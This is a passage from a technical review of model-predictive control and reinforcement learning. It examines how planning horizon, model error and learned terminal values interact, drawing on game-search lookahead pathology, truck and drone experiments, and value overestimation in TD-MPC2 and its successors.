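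$$C(H) = \delta\Big[\,R\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t + H\gamma^H V_{\max}\Big].$$

The sum covers the rewards within the plan, and the last term covers applying the terminal value to the wrong end state. Each score is now off by at most $C(H)+\gamma^H\varepsilon$, so for a planner that replans at every step, the earlier argument gives

$$L \le \frac{2\,[\,C(H)+\gamma^H\varepsilon\,]}{1-\gamma}.$$

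Take a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of up to 1, terminal values of up to 4 and a value error of 0.1. The largest possible loss is then:

| Horizon | $\delta = 0.001$ | $\delta = 0.002$ | $\delta = 0.004$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 | 1.94 | **2.09** |
| 3 | 1.68 | **1.91** | 2.36 |
| 11 | **1.45** | 2.27 | 3.91 |
| 20 | 1.53 | 2.82 | 5.40 |

The bold number in each column is the lowest bound for any horizon. Doubling the model error shortens the best horizon from 11 steps to 3, and doubling the error again shortens it to one. In the middle column, planning one step or three gives nearly the same bound, but planning 20 steps raises it by almost half.

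The best horizon is sometimes the shortest or the longest one available. Rewards of 1 at every step add up to 10 at this discount factor. If terminal values could also be as high as 10, $C(H)$ would simplify to $90\,\delta\,(1-\gamma^H)$. The bound would then fall with every extra step if $90\,\delta$ were less than $\varepsilon$, and the designer should plan as far ahead as possible. If $90\,\delta$ were more than $\varepsilon$, the bound would rise with every extra step, and the designer should plan only one step ahead.

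Sikchi and colleagues expect value errors to dominate when there is little data, which would favour planning several steps ahead. They report that doing so helped their system learn from less experience. However, their main theorem uses the largest model error at any state, and a model is usually most accurate near its training data. They also prove a version that uses the average error on that data, but it adds terms for how far the planner departs from the data.

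In practice nobody knows $\delta$ or $\varepsilon$, so a designer can't calculate the best horizon from these formulas. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid choosing one by averaging over horizons. Let $Q_i$ be the estimated value of an action when the planner uses $i$ model steps and then the learned value. Their estimate is

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\lambda^i Q_i + \lambda^H Q_H.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, the method uses only the learned value, and if $\lambda$ is 1, it is ordinary $H$-step planning. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and three steps, the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. $\lambda$ starts high, when the learned value is still poor, and is lowered as the value improves. The user must still choose a schedule for $\lambda$ in place of a horizon, but $\lambda$ can be changed more gradually.

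### Lookahead as a Newton step

The worst-case bound is discouraging, but many planners perform much better than their terminal values would suggest. AlphaZero's neural network can choose a chess move by itself, but in *Newton's method for reinforcement learning and model predictive control*, Bertsekas (2022) notes that these moves aren't good enough to beat strong human players. AlphaZero's strength comes from searching ahead and using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Bertsekas explains the improvement by showing that one step of lookahead is a step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation.

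Newton's method solves a difficult equation by replacing a curve with its tangent at the current guess. The point where the tangent crosses zero becomes the next guess. If the first guess is close enough, the error shrinks very quickly.

The doubling system from the section on stability shows how this applies to planning. There the true optimal cost is $p^*x^2$, where $p^*$ is about 31.3 and solves $p = F(p)$ with

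$$F(p) = 1 + \frac{40p}{10+p}.$$

Suppose the designer guesses a terminal weight of 30. The tangent to $F$ at 30 has height 31 and slope 0.25, so Newton's method solves

$$q = 31 + 0.25\,(q-30),$$

which gives $q = 31.33$. This is also the exact cost, for a starting deviation of 1, of running the one-step planner with terminal weight 30 for ever. The planner's choice fixes a control rule, and the cost of a fixed rule obeys a straight-line equation. That line is the tangent, because the rule is the best one for a terminal weight of 30 but not for other weights.

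The terminal weight was 1.32 too low, but the resulting controller costs only 0.014 more than the optimum. Other guesses do less well:

| Terminal weight | Error in the weight | Extra cost of the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.3 too low | 0.014 |
| 25 | 6.3 too low | 0.47 |
| 20 | 11.3 too low | 2.5 |
| 11 | 20.3 too low | 97 |
| 5 | 26.3 too low | Unlimited |
| 100 | 68.7 too high | 3.9 |

Near the right weight, halving the error cuts the extra cost to about a quarter. Below a weight of 10, the tangent's slope is more than 1 and the method fails. The controller also becomes unstable below this weight. Setting the weight too high does less harm because the curve flattens at higher weights.

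Planning further ahead gives Newton's method a better starting point. Each additional step applies $F$ once to the terminal weight before the Newton step. A weight of 5 becomes 14.3 with two steps of planning and 24.6 with three. The one-step controller is unstable, the two-step controller costs 46 per cent more than the optimum, and the three-step controller 2 per cent more. The extra steps are not Newton steps, and in a discounted problem each is only guaranteed to shrink the error by a factor of gamma, a reduction of just 1 per cent when gamma is 0.99.

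Bertsekas concludes from this that the planner should treat the first step as exactly as it can but may simplify the later ones. When outcomes are random, for example, it can average over all possible outcomes of the first step and then assume typical outcomes for the rest. This makes the search much smaller and, in his view, often reduces performance only slightly. By the same argument, discarding possible first actions too early can do serious harm.

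Hamze and colleagues cite this theory to argue that even a mediocre terminal cost gives a near-optimal policy after enough lookahead. The theory supports this, but how much lookahead is enough depends on the problem. Newton's method reliably improves a guess only within a certain region around the solution. Bertsekas says that when MPC performs poorly despite a good model, the terminal cost typically lies outside that region. He suggests a more powerful neural network or a longer lookahead, which can include simulating a default policy. In the doubling system, the region is every weight above 10, but he notes that it may be hard to describe in systems with more dimensions.

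In the waiting example, a small increase in the errors at the edge of the region takes the two-step planner from no loss to total loss. The planner collects at once when the errors at A and B are +0.98 and −0.98, but it loses everything when they are +1 and −1.

A terminal value $\hat V$ avoids this kind of failure if it is the exact value of some policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* proves that a one-step planner using such a $\hat V$ does at least as well as that policy from every state. This guarantee doesn't hold for an arbitrary $\hat V$. The values in the waiting example can't belong to any policy because they are inconsistent. A has a value of +1, but its only exit earns nothing and leads to B, so A should be worth −0.9 given the planner's estimate of B.

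## Does looking further ahead make up for a bad terminal value?

Each step added to a plan replaces part of the terminal value with predicted rewards. If the model is exact, this lowers the worst-case bound from the previous section. But in the waiting example, the planner collected its prize with one step of lookahead and lost it with two. Research on game-playing programs, which began to address this question in the 1970s, explains much of when extra depth helps or harms.

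### The horizon effect

A chess program typically searches a limited number of *half-moves* (one move by one player) and scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function, the terminal value of game search. The simplest evaluation function counts pieces, with a bishop worth about three pawns. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* presents a position from Hans Berliner's doctoral thesis. Any human player can see that Black's pawns will win the white bishop, but early programs looked only about three half-moves ahead.

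In a simplified example, Black can take White's bishop at the second half-move, but White can offer a pawn that Black has to take first, which delays the loss of the bishop by two half-moves. A program playing White that searches three half-moves ahead calculates that it will lose either a bishop or a pawn, so it gives up the pawn. On its next turn the bishop is in the same danger, so the program gives up another pawn, and it eventually loses the bishop as well.

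Searching deeper helps here, but slowly. At a depth of five half-moves, the program has to give up two pawns to delay the capture past the end of its search, which still scores better than losing a bishop. At seven it has to give up three, which scores as equally bad. Letting the bishop go scores clearly better only at a depth of nine. An evaluation function that detected a trapped bishop would have avoided the mistake at any of these depths.

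Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called this the *horizon effect* and attributed it to how the evaluation function interacts with the rules for ending the search. Many programs reduce it by following captures past the normal depth until the position is quiet. Following captures doesn't reveal a trap that takes several quiet moves to complete.

### When deeper search chooses worse moves

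Chess programs mostly use *minimax* search, which assumes that the program will choose the highest-value move on its own turns and the opponent will choose the lowest. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) credits Nau and Beal with discovering in 1979 and 1980 that this procedure can amplify errors in the evaluation function. In some games, searching deeper then makes decisions worse, which researchers call *lookahead pathology*.

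Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, demonstrates this pathology in a game that Judea Pearl had devised for another purpose. Each square of a board randomly contains a one or a zero. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, then the other player cuts the remainder horizontally and discards one half. They alternate until one square is left. The player who moves last wins if that square contains a one. The obvious evaluation function counts the ones left on the board.

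Nau calculated how often a program would pick the winning move when one of its two moves wins and the other loses. With 15 moves left, a program that looked one half-move ahead was right 58.8 per cent of the time, compared with 56.3 per cent for five half-moves and 50.1 per cent, about chance, for 13. (The program plays perfectly once its search comes within one move of the end.) The deeper searches chose worse even though they evaluated smaller boards, where the count of ones is far more reliable.

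Picking the best of several estimates favours those that are too high, and picking the worst favours those that are too low. Suppose each position offers five moves, and an evaluation function labels 30 per cent of the positions at the bottom of the search as won for the program and the rest as lost, each independently of its neighbours. One level up, where the program moves, it needs only one of its five moves to lead to a win, which happens in $1-0.7^5 = 83$ per cent of cases. One level above that, where the opponent moves, all five moves must lead to a win for the program, which happens in $0.83^5 = 40$ per cent of cases.

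| Half-moves above the bottom | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions that look won | 30% | 40% | 66% | 98% |

If the share at the bottom were 24.5 per cent, it would stay the same all the way up, so an error of 5.5 percentage points is enough to make nearly every position look won after six half-moves. The program then has no basis for choosing between its moves. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, proves that something similar happens in any game with enough moves per position, if the evaluation function gives its top score often enough and a position's score depends only weakly on the scores of nearby positions.

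Nau then compared Pearl's game with a variant in which every move adds or subtracts a point at random, and the total decides who wins. Neighbouring positions in the variant share most of their history, so they have similar strengths. The table shows how often the program chose correctly in simulations of 3,200 games, with seven moves left:

| Half-moves searched | Pearl's game, 2 moves per position | Pearl's game, 5 moves per position | Similar neighbours, 5 moves per position |
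|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 76.9% | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 53.8% | 99.8% |

Having five moves per position did harm only when neighbouring positions had unrelated values. A coarse evaluation function, which can give only a few different scores, also adds to the risk. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, studied all these factors together in simulated games. They also found that looking further ahead sometimes did harm in two chess endgames, in a modified version of the board game kalah and in the Eight Puzzle, where a player slides numbered tiles into order.

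### Why chess mostly escapes

A single chess move usually changes little, so most positions that follow from a strong position are also strong. Nau suggests this is one reason deeper search helps chess programs. The evaluation function's errors are also likely to be similar in similar positions, and an error that all end states share doesn't affect the choice of move.

Another reason is that chess games can end early. As Nau reports, Pearl showed that a program can avoid pathology in games like his only if each additional level of search cuts the evaluation error by more than half. Few evaluation functions improve that quickly. But a deeper search in chess also finds more checkmates and other endings, which the program can score exactly.

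In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) tested this explanation on Pearl's game. He changed the evaluation function to recognise some positions that one side is certain to win, such as a board with a full row of ones. He then had a player with increasing lookahead play sets of 100 games against one that saw only its next moves. The new evaluation function eliminated the harm from deeper search in every case where it had occurred with the old one.

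In an Eight Puzzle experiment in *Heuristic Search as Evidential Reasoning* (Hansson and Mayer, 2013), looking further ahead helped mostly because the estimated distances were exact near the solution. The program searched to a fixed depth and moved towards the state with the lowest estimated distance to the solution. Across 10,000 starting positions, deeper search led to better moves. Hansson and Mayer then changed the estimates at 17 of the puzzle's 181,440 states, all close to the solution, where they had been exact. With the changed estimates, the gains from searching deeper soon levelled off, and at large depths the program did little better than one that moved at random.

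Pathology occurs in the Eight Puzzle, which has no opponent, so it doesn't depend on minimax. *Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005) mentions another case in the same puzzle, with a neural network as the evaluation function, and *Thinking Too Much* describes pathology as a practical problem for programs that find paths. The evidence on how to prevent it is mixed. *Thinking Too Much* cites one finding favouring estimates that never exceed the true distance and another, from the Eight Puzzle, favouring pessimistic estimates.

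### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero and many other programs use Monte Carlo tree search instead of minimax. In UCT, its most popular form, the program repeatedly follows a line of play to a new position and evaluates it. It mostly follows moves that have had good results so far, but also tries moves it has rarely explored. The value of each move is the average of all the evaluations of positions reached through it.

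In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) test UCT on artificial games in which every position is either won or lost. When a player has a winning move, each of the other moves is a losing one with a fixed probability, which they call the *critical rate*. They prove that if this rate is 1 and UCT explores evenly enough, a larger search leads to worse decisions even if it evaluates every position perfectly.

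Averaging makes good and bad moves harder to tell apart as the search gets deeper. In a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, all positions one half-move after a winning move are won, compared with half of those one half-move after a blunder. Each further half-move halves this difference, so ten half-moves after the original move it is only 0.1 percentage points. The averages include lines in which either side blunders again, so the first blunder matters less and less. Minimax with perfect evaluations would avoid this problem, because it ignores moves that a good player would reject.

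Nguyen and Ramanujan also ran 500 games at each of many settings, with searches of 10 to 100,000 iterations. They drew the evaluation scores from those that Stockfish, a strong chess program, gives to real positions. With a critical rate of 1, larger searches made worse decisions regardless of the other settings. At 0.9, this happened mainly when positions offered many moves and UCT explored evenly, and at 0.5 it hardly happened. The evaluation scores were finely graded, so pathology does not require a coarse evaluation function.

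In samples of about 20,000 real chess positions each, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of positions had a critical rate above 0.9. This doesn't show that UCT gets worse with more search in chess, because the rate varies between chess positions but is constant in their artificial games. They leave open whether the problem occurs in real applications.

### Trucks in simulated traffic

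Hamze and colleagues varied both the horizon and the terminal cost in their truck experiment. The simulated highway had three lanes, other vehicles reacted to the truck, and the truck's sensors were slightly noisy. Each planning step lasted 0.2 seconds, so even a five-step plan covered only one second. Each controller drove 100 episodes, which ended after five minutes or at a collision.

The simulated default policy ran for 10 or 20 steps beyond the end of the plan. The table shows the average cost per step for each terminal cost, with the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision in brackets:

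| Horizon | Zero | Default policy, 10 steps | Default policy, 20 steps | Learned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234,519 (86%) | 65,159 (39%) | 65,150 (43%) | 1,475 (0%) |
| 2 | 1,769 (0%) | 1,072 (0%) | 5,851 (3%) | 585 (0%) |
| 3 | 830 (0%) | 3,261 (1%) | 6,395 (4%) | 329 (0%) |
| 4 | 1,259 (0%) | 3,978 (2%) | 5,129 (4%) | 979 (0%) |
| 5 | 754 (0%) | 2,499 (1%) | 2,390 (2%) | 1,872 (1%) |

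With a horizon of one step and a terminal cost of zero, the truck kept to its target speed of 25 metres per second and didn't brake. Hamze and colleagues attribute this to the high cost of braking once the gap ahead was already small, but their cost formula suggests the same reason as in the lane-keeping example, that braking adds to the cost immediately while its benefit comes after the horizon. The learned terminal cost prevented all the collisions, but so did a second planning step with no terminal cost. In this case, looking 0.2 seconds further ahead largely made up for a very bad terminal value.

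It is much less clear that three steps is the best horizon for the learned terminal cost. The standard deviation between episodes was 1,488 at three steps, more than four times the average cost, and 2,947 at four steps. The average costs at the two horizons differ by 650, which is only about twice the standard error of the difference if the episodes were independent. Three steps also gave the best result of 21 configurations, and the best result of that many is probably partly due to luck.

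A single collision adds about 668 to a controller's average cost. With a five-step horizon, the 1 per cent collision rate comes from one episode, and the penalty for that collision makes up more than a third of the average cost. Without it, the average would still be 1,204.

Hamze and colleagues explain the good result at three steps by the way their planner handles uncertainty. It keeps a larger distance from other vehicles the further ahead it has to predict them. They argue that three steps give it enough room to adjust to these margins, while the margins prevent mistakes that the terminal cost alone would miss. As evidence, they repeated the experiment without the sensor noise and the extra margins:

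| Horizon, learned network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With noise and margins | 1,475 | 585 | 329 | 979 | 1,872 |
| Without them | 883 | 257 | 1,015 | 300 | 2,178 |

At three steps, the cost was 1,015 without the margins and 329 with them. The penalty for a single collision in the repeat accounts for 671 of that difference of 686, so the explanation rests almost entirely on one episode. Two and four steps were best in the repeat, so the dip at three may be chance.

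Five steps was the worst horizon in both experiments, which suggests that looking further ahead may eventually do harm here. Ordinary prediction errors are unlikely to be the cause, because the predicted positions of other vehicles one second ahead were typically off by less than 15 centimetres, while the truck's target distance was more than 40 metres. However, the predictions assume that vehicles stay in their lanes, so they can miss one that is about to cut in. The learned terminal cost also kept most of its influence, since a discount factor of 0.98 still gives it a weight of 0.90 at five steps.

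All these results use one trained network. Hamze and colleagues trained five and used the first, which earned the lowest average reward of the five when it drove by itself. A different network might have a different best horizon. Hamze and colleagues also found that the network must learn from the same costs that the planner uses. When they gave speed more weight in training than in planning, the combined controller performed worse because the terminal cost was no longer on the same scale as the costs within the plan.

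Comparing controllers at the same horizon also favours the network, because it ignores the network's extra computing time. A three-step plan with the network took 92 milliseconds, while a five-step plan with no terminal cost took 17.5. The limit was 200 milliseconds, so the controller with no terminal cost could probably have looked further ahead, but the study tested no horizon longer than five steps.

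### When the simulated tail is too optimistic

Simulating the default policy for longer also looks further ahead, but it mostly made the truck drive worse. At horizons of two to five steps, the controllers with 20 simulated steps had 13 collisions in 400 episodes, while those with 10 had 4. Without noise and margins, the counts were 45 and 8. Hamze and colleagues describe the decline as consistent, although the average costs were almost the same at horizons of one and five.

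More surprisingly, both versions mostly did worse than a terminal cost of zero once the horizon was two steps or more. One explanation is that the simulated future is safer than the real one, because the default policy keeps a safe gap and changes lanes only when there is room, and the simulation assumes that other vehicles never change lanes. The cost figures fit this explanation, since at these horizons the controllers with 10 simulated steps changed lanes 33 to 62 per cent more often than those with a terminal cost of zero. The simulation presumably made the other lane look better than it was.

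A planner is guaranteed to do at least as well as its default policy only if the simulation is accurate. If the simulation leaves out a danger, simulating further ahead adds more steps that also leave it out.

### A drone that benefits from longer plans

*Soft MPCritic* (Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah, 2026) reports a case where a longer horizon helped. A simulated drone had to fly laps around a ring, avoid four obstacles and stay within limits on its tilt and speed. The planner used a learned terminal value. At each step, it tried 1,000 random variations of its current plan and gave the best-scoring ones the most weight.

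With a horizon of 20 steps, the drone learned to fly well within 200,000 steps of experience. It learned more slowly with shorter horizons, although a five-step planner also performed well after 2 million steps. The planner also produced the estimates used to train the terminal value, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit of a longer horizon came from better decisions in flight and how much from faster training.

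The benefit of looking further ahead also depended on good predictions and enough computation. The planner used four learned models, and performance dropped when Banker and colleagues replaced them with one. Longer plans need more samples because there are more possible action sequences to search.

Banker and colleagues gave the planner the drone's exact dynamics, but without a terminal value it could not reliably complete laps within the limits, even when it looked 20 steps ahead. They note that a longer horizon can help, but only with more samples.

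### What the added steps have to contribute

Extra steps help most when they reach real rewards or penalties. For the truck, looking one step further was enough to reveal the benefit of braking. The Eight Puzzle program improved mainly because it reached states whose exact distance to the solution was known. The model must also be accurate enough to predict those rewards, and the simulation of the default policy was not.

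If the important rewards still lie beyond the planning horizon, a longer plan still relies on an estimated value for its end state, and the planner has more estimates to choose from. With five actions per step, a one-step planner compares 5 end states and a three-step planner compares 125. If the errors in their values are independent and normally distributed, the largest of 5 errors is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 125 is 2.6 above it. Discounting offsets this increase only slightly when the discount factor is close to 1. If neighbouring end states have similar errors, the largest error stands out less and the planner is less likely to choose a plan because of it.

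A designer rarely knows how similar the errors are. Nguyen and Ramanujan therefore recommend measuring how performance changes with the amount of search before using a planner in a new application. The truck experiment shows that this measurement can take far more than 100 episodes when rare collisions account for most of the cost.

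## What happens when the terminal value is learned from the planner's own experience?

A planner that learns its terminal value from its own experience uses that value to choose actions, then uses the results to improve the value. An error in the value can therefore keep the planner away from the experience that would correct it. TD-MPC2, the system that plans three steps ahead, learns this way, and several research groups have measured how wrong its values become.

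Learning the terminal value from experience relies on *temporal-difference learning*, which updates the estimate for a state after a single step. Suppose the estimate for a state is 10 and the discount factor gamma is 0.9. The agent takes a step, earns 2 and arrives in a state with an estimate of 12. The target for the first state is then $2 + 0.9 \times 12 = 12.8$, so the learner moves its estimate part of the way from 10 towards 12.8. The learner doesn't have to wait for the task to end, but its target depends on the estimate for the second state, which may be wrong. If the second state is really worth only 5, the target should have been 6.5, and the update has moved the first estimate in the wrong direction.

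### How TD-MPC2 plans and learns

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes five learned parts in TD-MPC2. An encoder turns sensor readings into a list of 512 numbers, the *latent state*. A world model predicts the next latent state, a reward network predicts the reward, and a value network estimates the rewards that come later. A simple policy network proposes an action without planning.

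For each action, the system goes through these steps:

1. The encoder converts the current sensor readings into a latent state.
2. The planner draws 512 candidate sequences of three actions. It gets 24 of them by letting the learned policy act inside the world model, and draws the rest at random around the previous plan.
3. The world model and the reward network predict where each sequence leads and what it earns. The value network estimates what the learned policy would earn from the last state onwards.
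4. The planner keeps the 64 sequences with the highest totals and draws new candidates around them. It repeats this for six rounds, or eight if each action consists of 20 or more numbers.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, and the system stores what happened.

During training, the system draws short stretches of experience from a store of up to a million steps. The world model learns to predict the next latent state, so it never has to reconstruct the sensor readings. The value network learns $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the learned policy $\pi$ afterwards. After a step that earned $r$ and led to $s'$, its target is

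$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big).$$

The planner chose the action that led to $s'$, but the target is computed as if the learned policy selected every action from $s'$ onward. The policy learns to pick actions with a high $Q$, with a small bonus for randomness.

### Why the errors persist

As in game search, choosing the highest of several estimates favours those that are too high. When the policy picks an action this way, the inflated estimate goes into the target for the previous state, and the error can then spread to earlier states.

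The planner adds a second round of selection by comparing hundreds of action sequences and then searching near the best ones, so it tends to find end states with inflated values. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) point out in *EfficientTDMPC* that it can exploit errors in the world model in the same way. As a precaution, TD-MPC2 keeps several value networks and uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates in the training target (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026, *Beyond Policy Alignment*). But its planner scores plans with the average of two estimates, which doesn't correct for the selection.

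An agent that follows its own value estimates can usually correct an overestimate. It goes to the overvalued state, earns less than expected and lowers the estimate. In TD-MPC2, however, the planner chooses the robot's actions, while the value function estimates returns for the learned policy. Lin and colleagues call this difference *policy mismatch*. Suppose the policy would lunge forward in a situation where the planner always takes a careful step. The training target then depends on the value of lunging, but the stored experience contains no lunges from that situation. The network has to extrapolate the value, and the robot never gathers the experience that would test it.

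*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) explains why the policy and the planner come to choose different actions. The policy improves by moving towards nearby actions with a higher learned value. The best action it finds this way is unlikely to be the one the planner found, especially when each action consists of many numbers, as it does for a humanoid robot.

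Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a world of six states, two of which end the episode. The better end state gives a reward of 10. As an added illustration, suppose the other is worth 4 but has a learned value of 12, and that there is no discounting. From a starting state on the left, the route to the worse end state carries a penalty of 5. The planner compares 10 with $12 - 5 = 7$ and correctly goes to the better end state. It never visits the other one, so the learned value stays at 12. From a starting state on the right, neither route carries a penalty. The planner now compares 10 with 12, goes to the worse end state and receives 4 instead of 10.

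An agent that moved towards the highest learned value would have gone to the overvalued state from the left, earned 4 and corrected the estimate. The planner makes a better decision on the left by not going there, but its value estimate on the right is less accurate as a result.

By itself, the example shows only a delay, since a single start on the right would also correct the error. Lin and colleagues argue that such corrections are very difficult in practice, because errors build up as the policy and the value learn from each other. They prove an upper limit on how far the policy can fall behind the planner after each round of training. With a discount factor of 0.99 and three planning steps, this limit allows the gap to grow 66-fold in one round. The limit, which they call "quite loose", is far too loose to show that the gap does grow.

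Their experiments are better evidence. They trained TD-MPC2 for 2 million steps on a simulated humanoid running task, with planning horizons of one and three steps. With the one-step horizon, the value error grew steadily without levelling off. With the three-step horizon, it grew faster at first, but then its growth slowed.

### How large are the overestimates?

To measure the error, Lin and colleagues ran the learned policy for 100 episodes without the planner and compared its average discounted return with the value network's estimate at the start. These are the results for TD-MPC2, averaged over three training runs:

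| Task | Numbers in each action | Overestimate | Estimate as a multiple of the true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand (one-legged robot) | 4 | 15% | 1.2 |
| Dog-Trot | 38 | 231% | 3.3 |
| Humanoid on slopes | 61 | 746% | 8.5 |
| Humanoid running | 61 | 2,159% | 22.6 |

The errors are much larger on the tasks with more complicated actions, but the percentages also depend on the learned policy's return. In Spieler and Behnke's experiments, TD-MPC2's policy acting alone scored only 8 on the humanoid running task and 14 on the slopes. The benchmark counts 700 as success on both. When the true return is this small, even a moderate error is a large percentage of it.

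TD-MPC2 scored 237 on the slopes with planning, about 17 times as much as with the policy alone. A value 8.5 times too high for the policy could therefore still be too low for the planner. This comparison is rough because the scores are undiscounted and come from different training runs.

### How can a planner do well with such values?

If the estimated values of all end states are off by the same amount, the planner still chooses the same plan, as the earlier example with plans A and B showed. A three-step plan for a walking robot covers a fraction of a second, so the end states the planner compares are often alike, and the errors in their values may be alike too.

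An overestimate could also be proportional to the true value. Suppose every terminal value is 3.3 times too high, as the average was for the trotting dog. Plan A's advantage over plan B then grows from 2.75 to about 14, so the planner still makes the right choice.

The same error leads the planner to choose the wrong plan if plan B earns 16 within the horizon instead of 12. Plan B is then better by 1.25, but the inflated values make it look about 10 worse because they give the future too much weight relative to rewards within the horizon. A proportional overestimate therefore makes a planner give up too much immediate reward. It does no harm when the plan with the higher immediate reward also ends in the better state.

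Lin and colleagues credit lookahead with letting a planner tolerate an overestimate of 231 per cent, but at a discount factor of 0.99, three steps of planning lower the worst-case bound by only 2 per cent. A more likely explanation seems to be that the errors are similar across end states, although nobody has tested this directly on these tasks.

### Keeping the policy close to the planner

Lin and colleagues' remedy, TD-M(PC)², changes only how the policy learns. Whenever the planner acts, the system stores the probabilities the planner gave to different actions. The policy still learns to prefer actions with a high value, but a penalty discourages actions the planner was unlikely to take. As a result, the value network less often evaluates actions missing from the stored experience. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and adds no planning. The penalty starts only once the learned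 values have spread out enough, because applying it from the beginning sometimes hindered exploration.

On 14 humanoid tasks, the new version earned more than twice as much reward as TD-MPC2 on average after 2 million steps. This average leaves out one task with a different reward scale. The new version's value estimates were also much closer to the true returns. On seven other difficult tasks, it was only slightly better overall, with higher scores on the dog tasks and about the same scores on those with a simpler humanoid.

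Boyalakuntla and colleagues later trained TD-M(PC)² themselves. It scored 852 on humanoid running, where TD-MPC2 scored 196, and 902 on slopes, where TD-MPC2 scored 210. On the hardest balancing task, the two systems scored about the same, at 98 and 102. The comparison somewhat favours TD-M(PC)², the newer system, because it trained for 3 million steps, while TD-MPC2's scores came from published runs of 2 million.

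The strength of the penalty hardly mattered on the two tasks where Lin and colleagues varied it. A much weaker penalty worked about as well, and so did a policy that only imitated the planner and ignored the learned values.

*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (BMPC; Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy mainly by imitation. The policy proposes actions, the planner improves them, and the policy learns to copy the improved actions. The value network learns to estimate this policy's return. On seven difficult tasks, BMPC needed 90,000 steps on average to reach a score that took TD-MPC2 360,000.

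A better policy could help by suggesting better plans or by producing a better terminal value. To test which mattered, Wang and colleagues added an imitating policy to TD-MPC2. They first used it only to propose plans, while the value network kept learning from the original policy. Performance on Dog Run and Humanoid Run did not improve, even when both policies proposed plans. It did improve when the value network learned from the imitating policy instead. This is direct evidence that the terminal value had limited the planner's performance on these two tasks.

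Spieler and Behnke tested how well each system's policy performs with and without the planner:

| Task | TD-MPC2, policy alone | TD-MPC2, with planner | BMPC, policy alone | BMPC, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog Walk | 298 | 933 | 930 | 937 |
| Dog Run | 89 | 358 | 670 | 678 |
| Humanoid Walk | 142 | 899 | 930 | 917 |
| Humanoid on slopes | 14 | 237 | 250 | 442 |
| Humanoid running | 8 | 136 | 91 | 139 |

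On the first three tasks, BMPC's policy is almost as good as its planner, so a value function that is accurate for the policy is also fairly accurate for the planner. On the last two, where each action consists of 61 numbers, the planner still gets 1.5 to 1.8 times as much reward as the policy.

TD-MPC2's planner scores 933 on Dog Walk even though its terminal value estimates the return of a policy that scores 298. A value based on a weak policy can evidently support strong planning on some tasks. TD-MPC2 is less successful on Dog Run, where BMPC scores almost twice as high.

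Imitation is also difficult because the planner's stored actions go out of date as it improves. BMPC therefore replans from stored states, without moving the robot. Earlier methods of this kind replanned at least 99 per cent of their training examples. BMPC replans 20 stored states after every ten updates, which is equivalent to 0.8 per cent of its training examples and lengthens training by only 10 to 20 per cent.

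Evers and colleagues point out that this brings back part of the original problem. The robot never carries out the new plans, so if the planner chose one because of an error in the value or the world model, that error may never show up in the robot's experience. TD-M(PC)² keeps its policy close to actions the robot has tried, but those actions may be out of date.

### Low, flat values for good behaviour

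When Spieler and Behnke repeated the measurement of TD-MPC2's values on Dog Run, they found that the values were too high early in training but too low by the end. The errors were smaller than those Lin and colleagues had reported, and BMPC's errors were smaller still.

They then tested how the value networks rate good behaviour. They ran BMPC's much stronger policy and compared its actual returns with the estimates of networks from three differently trained systems:

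| Networks from | Estimates for BMPC's policy |
|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 trained without a planner | Much too low, and nearly the same for every episode |
| TD-MPC2 trained with its usual planner | Too low, but by much less, and fairly accurate for episodes with low returns |
| BMPC | Slightly too high, and accurate for episodes with high returns |

The networks trained without a planner made only small errors in estimating the value of their own policy. Their training included no high-reward behaviour, and Spieler and Behnke conclude that they therefore could not recognise it. The sampling planner tries more varied actions, which seems to have helped the networks trained with it.

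Another explanation is that these networks estimate the reward their own, weaker policy would earn if it took over. If the dog would soon fall under that policy from almost any running position, low and nearly equal values are correct. But they are little help to the planner, which then has to choose actions using only its three steps of predicted reward.

Spieler and Behnke's own planner, Dream-MPC, depends even more on a good policy. It takes five action sequences from the policy and adjusts each with one gradient step, in the direction that the learned networks predict will raise the total fastest. This takes 15 evaluations of the world model per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's planner. In a trained BMPC system, it raised the average score on eight standard control tasks from 711 to 725, and on eight humanoid tasks from 769 to 874. In a trained TD-MPC2 system, it lowered the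 average on the standard tasks from 657 to 433. Dream-MPC stays close to the policy's proposals, so it can't make up for a weak policy by searching widely.

On Dog Run, BMPC earned lower returns in episodes where the value error was larger. The rank correlation between error and return was −0.74 for the policy alone, −0.66 with the sampling planner and −0.59 with Dream-MPC. Replanning may make up for some of the errors, since the correlation was weaker with both planners. However, a fall reduces the return and can also make an earlier value estimate look too high, so the correlation doesn't show that value errors cause the poor episodes.

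### Do the newest systems still have the problem?

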